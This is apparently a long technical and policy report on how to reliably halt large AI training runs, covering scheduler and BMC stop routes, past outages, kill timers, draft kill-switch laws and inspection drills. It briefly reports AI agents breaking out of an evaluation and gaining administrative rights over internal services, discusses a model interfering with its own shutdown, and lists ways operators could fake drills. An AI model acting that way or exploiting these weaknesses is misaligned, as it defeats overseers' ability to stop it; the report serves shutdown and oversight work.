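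An administrator reported in a support ticket on SchedMD's tracker that a switch to another controller took longer than usual in March 2020. One job could not reach the controller when it needed to start its next piece of work. Other jobs continued because they didn't need the controller at that moment.

Slurm's controller marks a node as down after it has been unresponsive for the time set by SlurmdTimeout, which is 300 seconds by default. The controller may then try to kill the node's jobs, but it can't if the node is unreachable. Some sites use a longer limit. One administrator in SchedMD's *Increasing SlurmdTimeout beyond 300 Seconds* (2024) reported using 1,200 seconds, so a dead node could go unmarked for 20 minutes.

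Kubernetes behaves similarly. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), OpenAI's account of an outage that year, says that the data plane, which runs the workloads, can operate largely without the control plane. But OpenAI's services needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, and they began failing as their stored copies expired over about 20 minutes.

A training run would probably last longer. Its ranks normally look up addresses when they start and then keep their connections open, so they may not need the name service again until the run restarts. Shutting down the control plane is therefore a poor way to stop a run. The scheduler can't start new jobs, but the ranks keep training and the operator loses the usual means of killing them.

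### The BMC's chain

The BMC route avoids the scheduler and the nodes' operating systems but has its own dependencies:

| Dependency | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Management network | The operator can't reach the BMCs behind the failed part |
| Inventory of addresses | The operator can't find the run's BMCs, or switches off the wrong nodes |
| Credentials | The BMCs refuse the request |
| BMC firmware | The BMC doesn't respond, or reports the wrong power state |

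The inventory and credentials are easy to overlook because they are only data. If the emergency script gets its list of nodes from Kubernetes and its passwords from a password store that also runs on Kubernetes, it may fail when the Kubernetes control plane fails, even though every BMC is working. Keeping a recent copy of the list and passwords on a secured computer attached to the management network avoids this.

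### What both routes share

Most companies use one identity system to check staff passwords for everything, including the scheduler and the tools that control the BMCs. They also tend to have one name service (DNS), which translates names such as `node0017` into network addresses. Operators may reach the scheduler and the BMCs through the same office network or remote-access service, and the same few administrators often run all of these systems.

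These shared parts largely determine how much protection a second route adds. Suppose each route has five central dependencies that each work 99.9% of the time, so a route fails about 0.5% of the time. If the two routes share no dependencies and their faults are unrelated, both fail together about 0.0025% of the time (0.5% × 0.5%). If they share one dependency, such as the login service, both fail together at least 0.1% of the time, about 40 times as often.

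The 99.9% is an assumption, and real faults are often related. An operator can look for shared dependencies by listing everything each emergency script contacts.

### OpenAI, December 2024

On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service across its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. The service made every node send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's API servers, and each request used more resources in larger clusters. This overloaded the API servers in most of the large clusters and brought down their control planes.

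OpenAI identified the cause at 3:16 pm, the same minute customers began to notice problems. Engineers only had to remove the new service to fix it, but they needed the control plane to do that and couldn't reach it. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later, at 4:36, and the last at 7:38, ending an outage of 4 hours and 22 minutes.

Removing a service and deleting a training Job both go through the API server. If OpenAI had needed to delete a Job in one of the affected clusters that afternoon, its staff would probably have had the same problem. The four-minute estimate for stopping the example run through Kubernetes applies only when the API server is responding.

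The engineers tried three remedies at once: making the clusters smaller, adding API servers and blocking network access to the administrative interface. The block kept out new expensive requests and gave the servers time to recover. A block like this could also keep out an emergency stop script unless engineers had made an exception for it.

OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster without problems. An emergency stop that works on ten nodes can likewise fail on thousands. After the outage, the company said it would build a "break-glass" mechanism, an emergency way for engineers to reach the API servers in any circumstances. It also planned to test how long workloads could survive without the control plane. Longer survival would make its services more reliable, but a training run could also continue for longer while nobody can reach it through Kubernetes.

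### Meta, October 2021

Meta, then called Facebook, lost both normal and out-of-band access to its network on October 4, 2021. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command accidentally disconnected all the data centres. A bug prevented an audit tool from blocking the command.

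The company's name servers were still running. Engineers had programmed them to withdraw their addresses from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres, since that normally indicated a bad connection at one location. This time the servers at every location withdrew their addresses, so nobody could find them. The loss of the name service also broke many internal tools engineers used to investigate outages.

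Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where they had to get through physical security and then work on equipment designed to be hard to modify. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), the summary of a talk by a Meta engineer.

Facebook doesn't explain why its out-of-band access failed. A network designed to be separate can still fail in the same accident as the main network, so an operator has to test it with the main network and name service switched off.

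The failure cut the links between Facebook's data centres, but Facebook doesn't report that the networks inside them failed. A training run contained in one building might therefore have continued for hours while nobody outside could stop it.

A bug in the audit tool let a harmful command through, and a different bug in an approval check for stop commands could just as easily block a necessary stop. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming that such a tool could be a single point of failure.

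### Google Cloud, June 2019

On June 2, 2019, when maintenance began at one Google data centre, automation software stopped jobs there that controlled Google's network, according to Google Cloud (2019). Staff had mistakenly configured these jobs to stop during maintenance, and a bug let the software stop them at several other locations too.

The network ran normally for several minutes without its control jobs. It then withdrew routes between some locations, which left much less capacity for the remaining traffic. Customers had problems for between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes, depending on their region.

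An alert reached engineers within two minutes, but they didn't find the cause and halt the automation until 13:01, 76 minutes after the start. Their diagnostic tools shared the congested network with everyone else's traffic, and some engineers had to travel to secure facilities as part of the backup plan. Restarting the control jobs took even longer, because stopping every copy at a location had erased configuration data that engineers had to rebuild.

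The outage is evidence that existing software can stop jobs at several sites from one instruction. It also shows why an emergency stop needs a precise list of targets. If the list includes the jobs that run the network or the login service, the operator may be unable to confirm the stop or correct the mistake.

Google decided to make its cluster software reject any request to stop jobs at several physical locations at once, whoever sent it. This is a sensible protection against accidents, but it could also reject a genuine order to stop a training run that spans several sites. An operator with a similar safeguard therefore needs an authorised exception or a script that stops each site separately.

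### When an intruder controls part of the chain

In these outages, broken systems mostly failed to respond, but a system under an intruder's control may respond with false information. Someone with administrative rights over the scheduler could interfere with a stop order, restart the work or change the records the operator uses to confirm the stop. An employee could do the same with the rights they already have for their job.

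AI agents are also a realistic concern, since OpenAI reports that its agents gained administrative rights over a shared internal service in 2026. An operator stopping a run because of the model's behaviour should consider whether the model could have gained access to the systems that carry the order.

After an ordinary fault, the operator should block restarts first and then kill the run. If an intruder may control the scheduler, a block there offers little protection, so the operator should cut the power first. The operator should then confirm that the power is off using equipment the intruder can't reach, such as a separate power meter. If the intruder may also control the baseboard management controllers, someone has to disconnect the power by hand.

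Since the July incident, OpenAI has built network controls meant to ensure that an intrusion into one workload or service alone doesn't give access to other internal networks. The management network needs the same protection. If training software can send requests to the BMCs, the two routes aren't independent during an attack, even if they have separate cables.

### Known attacks on BMCs

BMCs have serious security flaws. The best-known recent one is CVE-2024-54085, which the security company Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025. It lets an attacker bypass the login check in MegaRAC, BMC firmware from the company AMI that several server manufacturers use. It received the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025, it became the first BMC flaw in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

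An attacker with control of a BMC could switch a node off or interfere with an operator's attempt to do so. AMI has released a fix, but server manufacturers had to include it in their own firmware, and operators have to install the update on every affected machine. An inventory of each BMC's firmware version makes it much easier to find the machines that still need the update.

A BMC's reports can also be false. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that attackers had hidden in the firmware of HPE's BMCs and used to wipe servers' disks. The malware blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed. Nobody has reported malware that fakes a power-off during a training run, but this case is a good reason not to rely on the BMC alone to confirm one.

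### Separate credentials and networks

The cheapest remedy is a set of emergency accounts, for both the scheduler and the BMCs, that work when the company's identity system is down. Each site could keep the credentials in a safe and alert several people whenever someone uses them. The main drawback is upkeep, because people rarely use these accounts and may not notice that a password has expired. An intruder could also steal the extra credentials.

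If different people administer the scheduler and the BMCs, and neither group can control the other's system, one dishonest employee can't block both ways of stopping a run. A small company may not have enough staff for this, particularly at night, but it can still let one person on duty stop a run and require a second person's approval to restart it or switch nodes back on.

An independent management network costs more. The example cluster has 4,096 BMCs, which would need 86 switches with 48 ports each, plus cabling and a connection out of the building that doesn't use the main network. The management network also needs its own name service or a list of fixed addresses. Many data centres already have most of this equipment, so the extra expense may mainly be the outside connection and the work of removing shared dependencies.

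Facebook found that its protections against intruders slowed its recovery from an outage in 2021, but still thought the added security was worth the delay because such outages should be rare. Quick access may matter more to a company worried about its own models attacking its systems. Trained staff who already have permission to enter can avoid much of the delay, so such a company wouldn't necessarily have to weaken its security.

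### A kill timer on each node

A kill timer works even if the network fails and no order can reach the nodes. A small program on each node counts down from, say, 30 minutes, and a central service regularly sends a signed message that resets the countdown. If no message arrives in time, the program kills the ranks on its node. To stop the run, the operator ends the messages.

A shorter countdown stops a run sooner but is more likely to end it during an outage. A 30-minute timer can take up to 30 minutes to stop a run, so it is a backup for the faster methods. It would also end the run if the central service failed for more than 30 minutes. In an outage as long as OpenAI's in 2024, the example cluster would have lost almost four hours of training, or about 127,000 accelerator-hours. An eight-hour timer would have lasted through all three outages above, but a model could do a great deal in that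 time.

Lost messages can also set off very short timers by mistake. Suppose the service sends one message a minute and each node independently misses one in 1,000. If the timer fires after two missed messages in a row, some node in the example cluster would stop by mistake about six times a day, and each time the whole synchronous run would halt. If it fires after three, this would happen about once every 170 days. With a 30-minute timer, nearly all false stops would come from failures of the central service or the network.

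An ordinary software timer can't end a process that SIGKILL can't end. Many BMCs include a watchdog timer that can cut a node's power if the operating system stops resetting it. An operator could let the node reset this watchdog only while the node has valid permission. But someone with full control of the node's operating system might keep resetting the watchdog anyway. A timer that must withstand such an attacker should check the signed messages on separate hardware.

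The timer must also keep the recovery loop from starting new ranks without permission. None of the operators discussed here reports using such a timer on a frontier training run, so its rate of false stops in practice is unknown.

### Staff at the breakers

A person who can open the right breaker doesn't need the scheduler, the BMCs or any computer network. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so a site needs at least five employees to cover holidays and illness. Large data centres usually have technicians on duty already, and training them to open the breaker costs less than hiring new staff.

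Technicians cutting power by hand need accurate labels showing which breakers supply the run's nodes. They also need a way to check that an order is genuine when the company's messaging and login systems are down, such as a printed telephone list and an agreed code. Without such a check, someone could shut down a cluster with a hoax call, but if the check is too strict, a technician might refuse a real order.

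### The risk of a false stop

Every additional way to stop a run could also be used, by mistake or on purpose, to stop one that should have continued. Slurm's controller, for example, has a start-up option that clears its saved state and kills all jobs, and the manual Ubuntu publishes warns that administrators would rarely want it on a working cluster. An emergency switch could also cause failures. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) observes that OpenAI's outage came from a system meant to improve reliability, and treats it as further evidence that such systems can cause failures.

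One false stop does little harm to a training run. If the example cluster loses 15 minutes of work and takes an hour to restart, it loses 40,960 accelerator-hours. That is 0.014% of the cluster's computing for the year, or about $82,000 at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour. If an attacker triggered the switch every day, the loss would rise to about 5%, which would make the switch a useful tool for sabotage or extortion.

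The cost would be far higher if the switch also covered the machines that serve customers. Limiting it to training runs, generation workers and sandboxes keeps most of its safety value and removes the worst commercial risk. An operator may also need to stop a model that is serving customers, but that should require a separate command with stricter approval.

OpenAI says it ultimately wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. These would save the time people take to decide, but a faulty monitor could stop many runs before anyone noticed. Letting the monitor freeze runs but not kill them would limit the damage.

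Regular drills would reveal many of these problems before an emergency. Facebook had practised taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and credits those drills with helping it restore service safely after its 2021 outage, but it had never simulated losing the whole backbone. A useful drill for a training cluster would be to start a large test job, cut off access to the usual login service, name service and scheduler, and time how long staff take to stop the job.

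## What could a government licence require, and how could it be checked?

A government licence to train large models could require the operator to show an inspector, in a test, that it can bring a training run to a specified end state within a set time. None of the four texts discussed below contains a complete condition of this kind, and only one of them, a Texas electricity law, is in force.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

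Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill, H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On November 26 it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in January.

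The July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference (its answering of requests), cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and "shut down such technology". The draft doesn't define "shut down", so a company couldn't tell whether it has to terminate processes, cut the power or bar a restart. It also sets no time limit.

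If a serious incident occurs, the department could order a company to use any of these abilities. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify this through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

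All of that checking comes after an order, and the draft requires no test beforehand, so an emergency could be the first time anyone learns that a company's stop script doesn't work. A technical defect also doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Thirty days is reasonable for paperwork, but a company that finds an expired password on an emergency account could go a month without being able to stop a run and still not break the law.

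The maximum fines exceed the cost of computing. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the example cluster costs about $1.6 million a day. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

### Does the bill reach a training run?

The draft never mentions training, and it is doubtful that its definitions cover a run in progress. A model is covered only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a 60-day run on the example cluster would cost about $94 million, so it would finish below the threshold unless the department also counted other work on the model. At $3, the run would not be covered until day 43, when its cost would pass $100 million.

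The company must also offer the technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in training has earned nothing, but the department could argue that a company that qualifies through an older model has the same duties for all its expensive models, including unreleased ones. Broadband Breakfast reads the draft more narrowly, as covering only systems that companies offer to others.

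An emergency order also requires an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began during an internal evaluation, so it might not qualify. But the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had broken out. The company would have to obey while a court settled the question, because an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Adding a sentence that names training runs and internal evaluations would remove most of this doubt.

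### California, Britain and Texas

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as including the end of a covered model's training. Before starting to train, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". Companies renting out large clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down a customer's training, which matters because these companies, not their customers, normally control the BMCs.

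In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have allowed regulations letting a minister order a data centre to shut down in an AI emergency (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). He told the House of Commons that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version of the clause in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

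The Lords version comes closest to a testable condition. Operators of data centres used for training would have to install whatever equipment they need to comply, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

Sobel's version required the emergency to involve an AI system available to many people or to essential services, which would have excluded a model still in testing. Clement-Jones's version in the Lords includes any AI system operating from a data centre, but the system must still have contributed to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk.

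The British government resisted the amendment, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). On October 19 it tabled its own amendment, intended to help it learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A regulator would need similar powers to check whether an operator can stop a training run.

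Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, deals with electricity shortages. It requires large sites that connect after 2025, generally those using 75 megawatts (MW) or more, to have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts. The utility can do this without the site's scheduler, BMCs or staff, so the law is a useful model for an independent way to stop a training run.

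However, the Texas law has large gaps as a way to stop training. At Meta's planning ratio, the example cluster needs about 45 MW, well under the threshold. A site with its own generators could also keep training after the utility disconnects it, and the grid operator would be satisfied because the site's demand on the grid had fallen.

| Text | Status | Covers training runs | Time limit for a stop | Check before an emergency |
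|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | In committee in November 2026 | Not named | None | None required |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Named | "Promptly" | Yearly outside audit |
| UK amendment (Lords version) | Proposed in August 2026; government opposed | Through their data centres | None | Regular exercises |
| Texas SB 6 | In force | Only as electricity demand | Left to grid rules | Equipment installed before connection |

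### Is it technically straightforward?

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are confined to data centres. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to dangerous AI development. They also give data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips, their highest readiness rating, which means that no technological hurdle remains.

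The claim holds up well for a run that the operator has identified. Slurm, Kubernetes and BMCs already have commands that can stop it, and an operator with a prepared script could probably stop the example run in minutes. An authority willing to cut power to the whole building needs even less precision, if it also disconnects the batteries and generators. Both are easy compared with shutting down an AI that has spread to personal computers, which is the comparison Barnett and colleagues make. They doubt that such a shutdown is feasible at all.

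Identifying what to stop is harder than stopping it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found the last checkpoint of the model family nine days after its first containment measures, though shutting it down was presumably simple once staff knew about it.

Even if the general claim is true, a particular company may not be able to stop a particular run in ten minutes. A forgotten recovery loop or a shared login service could prevent it, and nobody can rule out these problems without testing the cluster.

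### A condition that can be tested

A licence condition for the example cluster could read as follows, with every time limit counted from the moment the operator receives a stop order:

1. The licensee keeps a current list of every job, node and site that belongs to the run, including generation workers and sandboxes.
2. Within 5 minutes, staff verify the order, freeze the generation workers and sandboxes, and block restarts at every site.
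3. Within 15 minutes, all of the run's processes have ended on at least 99.5% of its nodes.
4. Within 60 minutes, every remaining node is free of the run's processes or powered off.
5. By a separate route, the licensee can power off at least 99.5% of the nodes within 30 minutes, without using the scheduler or the company's usual login and name services.
6. Nobody restarts the run, or continues it from a checkpoint on any cluster, until two named officers and the regulator approve.
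7. The licensee preserves the last complete checkpoint and the logs, but doesn't delay the stop to save a new checkpoint.

The time limits include a margin for error. Kubernetes with default settings should need a little over four minutes for the healthy nodes, and item 3 allows ten minutes after restarts are blocked. The BMC route should take five or six minutes on 4,096 nodes and about 17 minutes on 12,500, so the 30-minute limit would also suit a much larger cluster. Under item 3, only the processes have to be terminated, so accelerators can reduce their power gradually where the utility requires it.

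The figure of 99.5% allows 20 stragglers among 4,096 nodes. A limit of 99.9% sounds stricter but would make a poor test. It allows only four stragglers, and if one node in 1,000 fails to stop cleanly, chance alone would produce more than four in about 39% of drills. At 99.5%, the same operator would nearly always pass, while one with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would average 41 stragglers and nearly always fail. (This assumes that nodes fail independently. A storage fault that affects a thousand nodes should fail the drill, because it would also spoil a real stop.)

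The regulator should decide which runs need a licence by the number of accelerators they use, since it can know that number before training starts. A run may cross a spending threshold, like the one in the House bill, only near its end. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider needs a licence too, because only the provider can carry out item 5.

### Running a drill

An inspector can observe each item in the condition. The best test is a timed drill on the real run, because a small test job may lack the hot spares, recovery software and heavy storage traffic that make a real run hard to stop. An operator should practise on test jobs first.

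A drill could go like this:

1. The operator gives the inspector the list of jobs and nodes, and the inspector compares it with the number of accelerators in the building.
2. At a time the staff don't know in advance, the inspector sends a stop order through the emergency channel, together with a random number.
3. The staff carry out the order while a second inspector watches the power meters in the data hall.
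4. When the operator reports that the run has stopped, the inspector picks 60 nodes at random and checks each one.
5. An engineer tries to restart the run, once as the original job and once under a new name. Both attempts should fail.
6. The inspector waits 20 minutes for any automatic restart, then approves the resumption.

Twenty minutes is long enough to catch the restarts described earlier, since a Slurm requeue can take about seven minutes and Kubernetes may wait six minutes between retries. If 5% of the nodes were still running, a random check of 60 nodes would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% were still running, the inspector would have to check about 300 nodes to have the same chance of finding one.

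At least one drill a year should use the separate route, with the scheduler and the usual login and name services blocked for the staff taking part. If the site is large, the operator should tell the grid company beforehand, and can do so without telling the people on duty.

### Signed logs and power readings

Each node can sign its report of the stop with a secret key held in a security chip on its board. The signature shows which node sent the report and that nobody has changed it since. If each report includes the inspector's random number, the operator can't have prepared it before the drill.

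The operator can also link the log entries by adding to each one a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash. If the inspector keeps a copy of the latest hash, the operator can't change earlier entries unnoticed. A report may still have been false when the node signed it, because software that falsely reports an empty node can also sign that report.

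Power readings provide evidence from outside the computers. With H100s, ending the example run should cut demand by about 22 MW, which a meter for the whole hall would show clearly, but that meter wouldn't reveal a few nodes that were still training. Each such node uses about 5 kW more than an idle one, so a meter with an error of 1% at full load (about 229 kW, counting only the GPUs) could miss nearly 50 of them. Meters on each row or rack would detect smaller numbers. On accelerators that reduce their power gradually, the inspector has to wait several minutes for a useful reading.

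### What an operator could fake

An operator that wanted to pass without being able to stop its run would have several options:

| Deception | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Having experts wait at their keyboards | Unannounced drills, including at night |
| Stopping a decoy job while the real run continues | A count of all accelerators, and meters on every row |
| Deleting the records of nodes that are still running | The list of nodes from before the drill, and random checks |
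| Switching off other equipment so that total power falls | Separate meters for the run's racks |
| Removing the block on restarts after the inspector leaves | Repeat visits, and signed logs of changes to the block |
| Continuing from a copied checkpoint at an undeclared site | Nothing in the drill itself |

Undeclared sites are the most serious problem, because inspectors can only test clusters the regulator knows about. Finding the others takes a much broader system of inspection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory, monitoring electricity use and inspecting suspected sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. This system would be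 far more intrusive than a few drills a year, and it is meant to enforce a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes another option, a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that stop working without a valid operating licence. A copied checkpoint would be of little use on unlicensed chips. Barnett and colleagues give hardware controls like these their lowest rating for readiness, so a government licence issued today would have to rely on inspectors and meters.

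### What drills cost

A drill that stops the run through the scheduler might lose 15 minutes of work since the last checkpoint, then take 10 minutes for the stop, 20 for the wait and 15 for the restart. That is one hour on 32,768 accelerators, worth about $66,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour. A power-off drill takes longer because the nodes have to boot and pass their hardware checks. If it takes 125 minutes, it uses about 68,000 accelerator-hours, worth about $137,000.

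Four scheduler drills and one power-off drill a year would therefore take about 199,000 accelerator-hours, worth $400,000. This is 0.07% of the cluster's yearly computing. By comparison, Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3 to 5% of its GPU time to ordinary interruptions. Inspectors, meters and staff time would add to the cost, and a few nodes may not restart after a power cut. Even if the total were several times this estimate, cost would be a weak argument against drills at large companies.

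The regulator could run shutdown drills with less lost training time by using pauses the operator already plans, such as those to change code or data. If the operator tells the inspector about these pauses in advance, the inspector can turn one into a drill without warning the staff on duty.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. This would take up only ten minutes a year, but five minutes is too short to power off the example cluster through its BMCs, let alone to see whether the run restarts. Stopping every service at once would also disrupt customers and could cause a large, sudden drop in electricity demand. Separate drills on training runs avoid both problems and give the inspector more to observe.

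### Misuse of the power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine Reason that the House bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). A government could, for example, stop a run to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor.

Under the draft, an order has to be proportionate, and the department has to report it to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department then has five days to reply, with silence counting as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force throughout, so the example cluster could stand idle for a week before the department replied, which would cost about $11 million. A better rule would make each order expire after perhaps three days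 unless a judge extends it. The British amendment would let the High Court cancel the requirements or order compensation.

Even without a law on stop orders, the government may already be able to force companies to shut down AI models by using a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A law on stop orders could at least set conditions and deadlines for using them.

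The British government's objection to turning AI off applies mostly to models that hospitals, banks or other services depend on, whereas a training run has no customers. However, the amendment would let a minister close an entire data centre, which might hold both training runs and models in use. The minister would have less reason to do that if a licensed operator could stop one run without shutting down anything else.

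### Work moved elsewhere

Companies might move their training to a country without such a licence. Drills that use 0.07% of a cluster's computing give them little reason to move, but fear of an arbitrary stop order might give them one. An actual order creates a much stronger incentive, because anyone who has the checkpoint can continue the run abroad. Item 6 forbids the licensee from doing this, but a regulator can't enforce it against someone beyond its jurisdiction.

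A licence also applies in only one country, which matters if a government wants to stop a whole line of research. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is a strong argument against relying on one country's licence to prevent a dangerous model from being built. The argument is weaker when the aim is to stop one run that is attacking other companies' systems.

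Much of the computing relevant to Britain is already abroad. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports the complaint that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. A minister in London could close a British data centre but couldn't stop a run in Texas without help from the company or the American government.

### A false sense of safety

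Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's minimum and doing no more. Any fixed test carries this risk, especially one that companies can rehearse. Regulators can reduce it by varying the drills and publishing each operator's measured times, so that a company gets credit for stopping its run in three minutes rather than fourteen.

A good drill result also doesn't show whether anyone would notice a problem in time to give the order. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. A run that can be stopped in ten minutes may still do harm for weeks if its monitoring misses the problem.

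The regulator should report exactly what the inspector saw during the drill, for instance that 4,088 of 4,096 nodes stopped within seven minutes on a given night and that two attempts to restart the run failed. It should not certify the model or the company as safe, because the drill tests much less than that.
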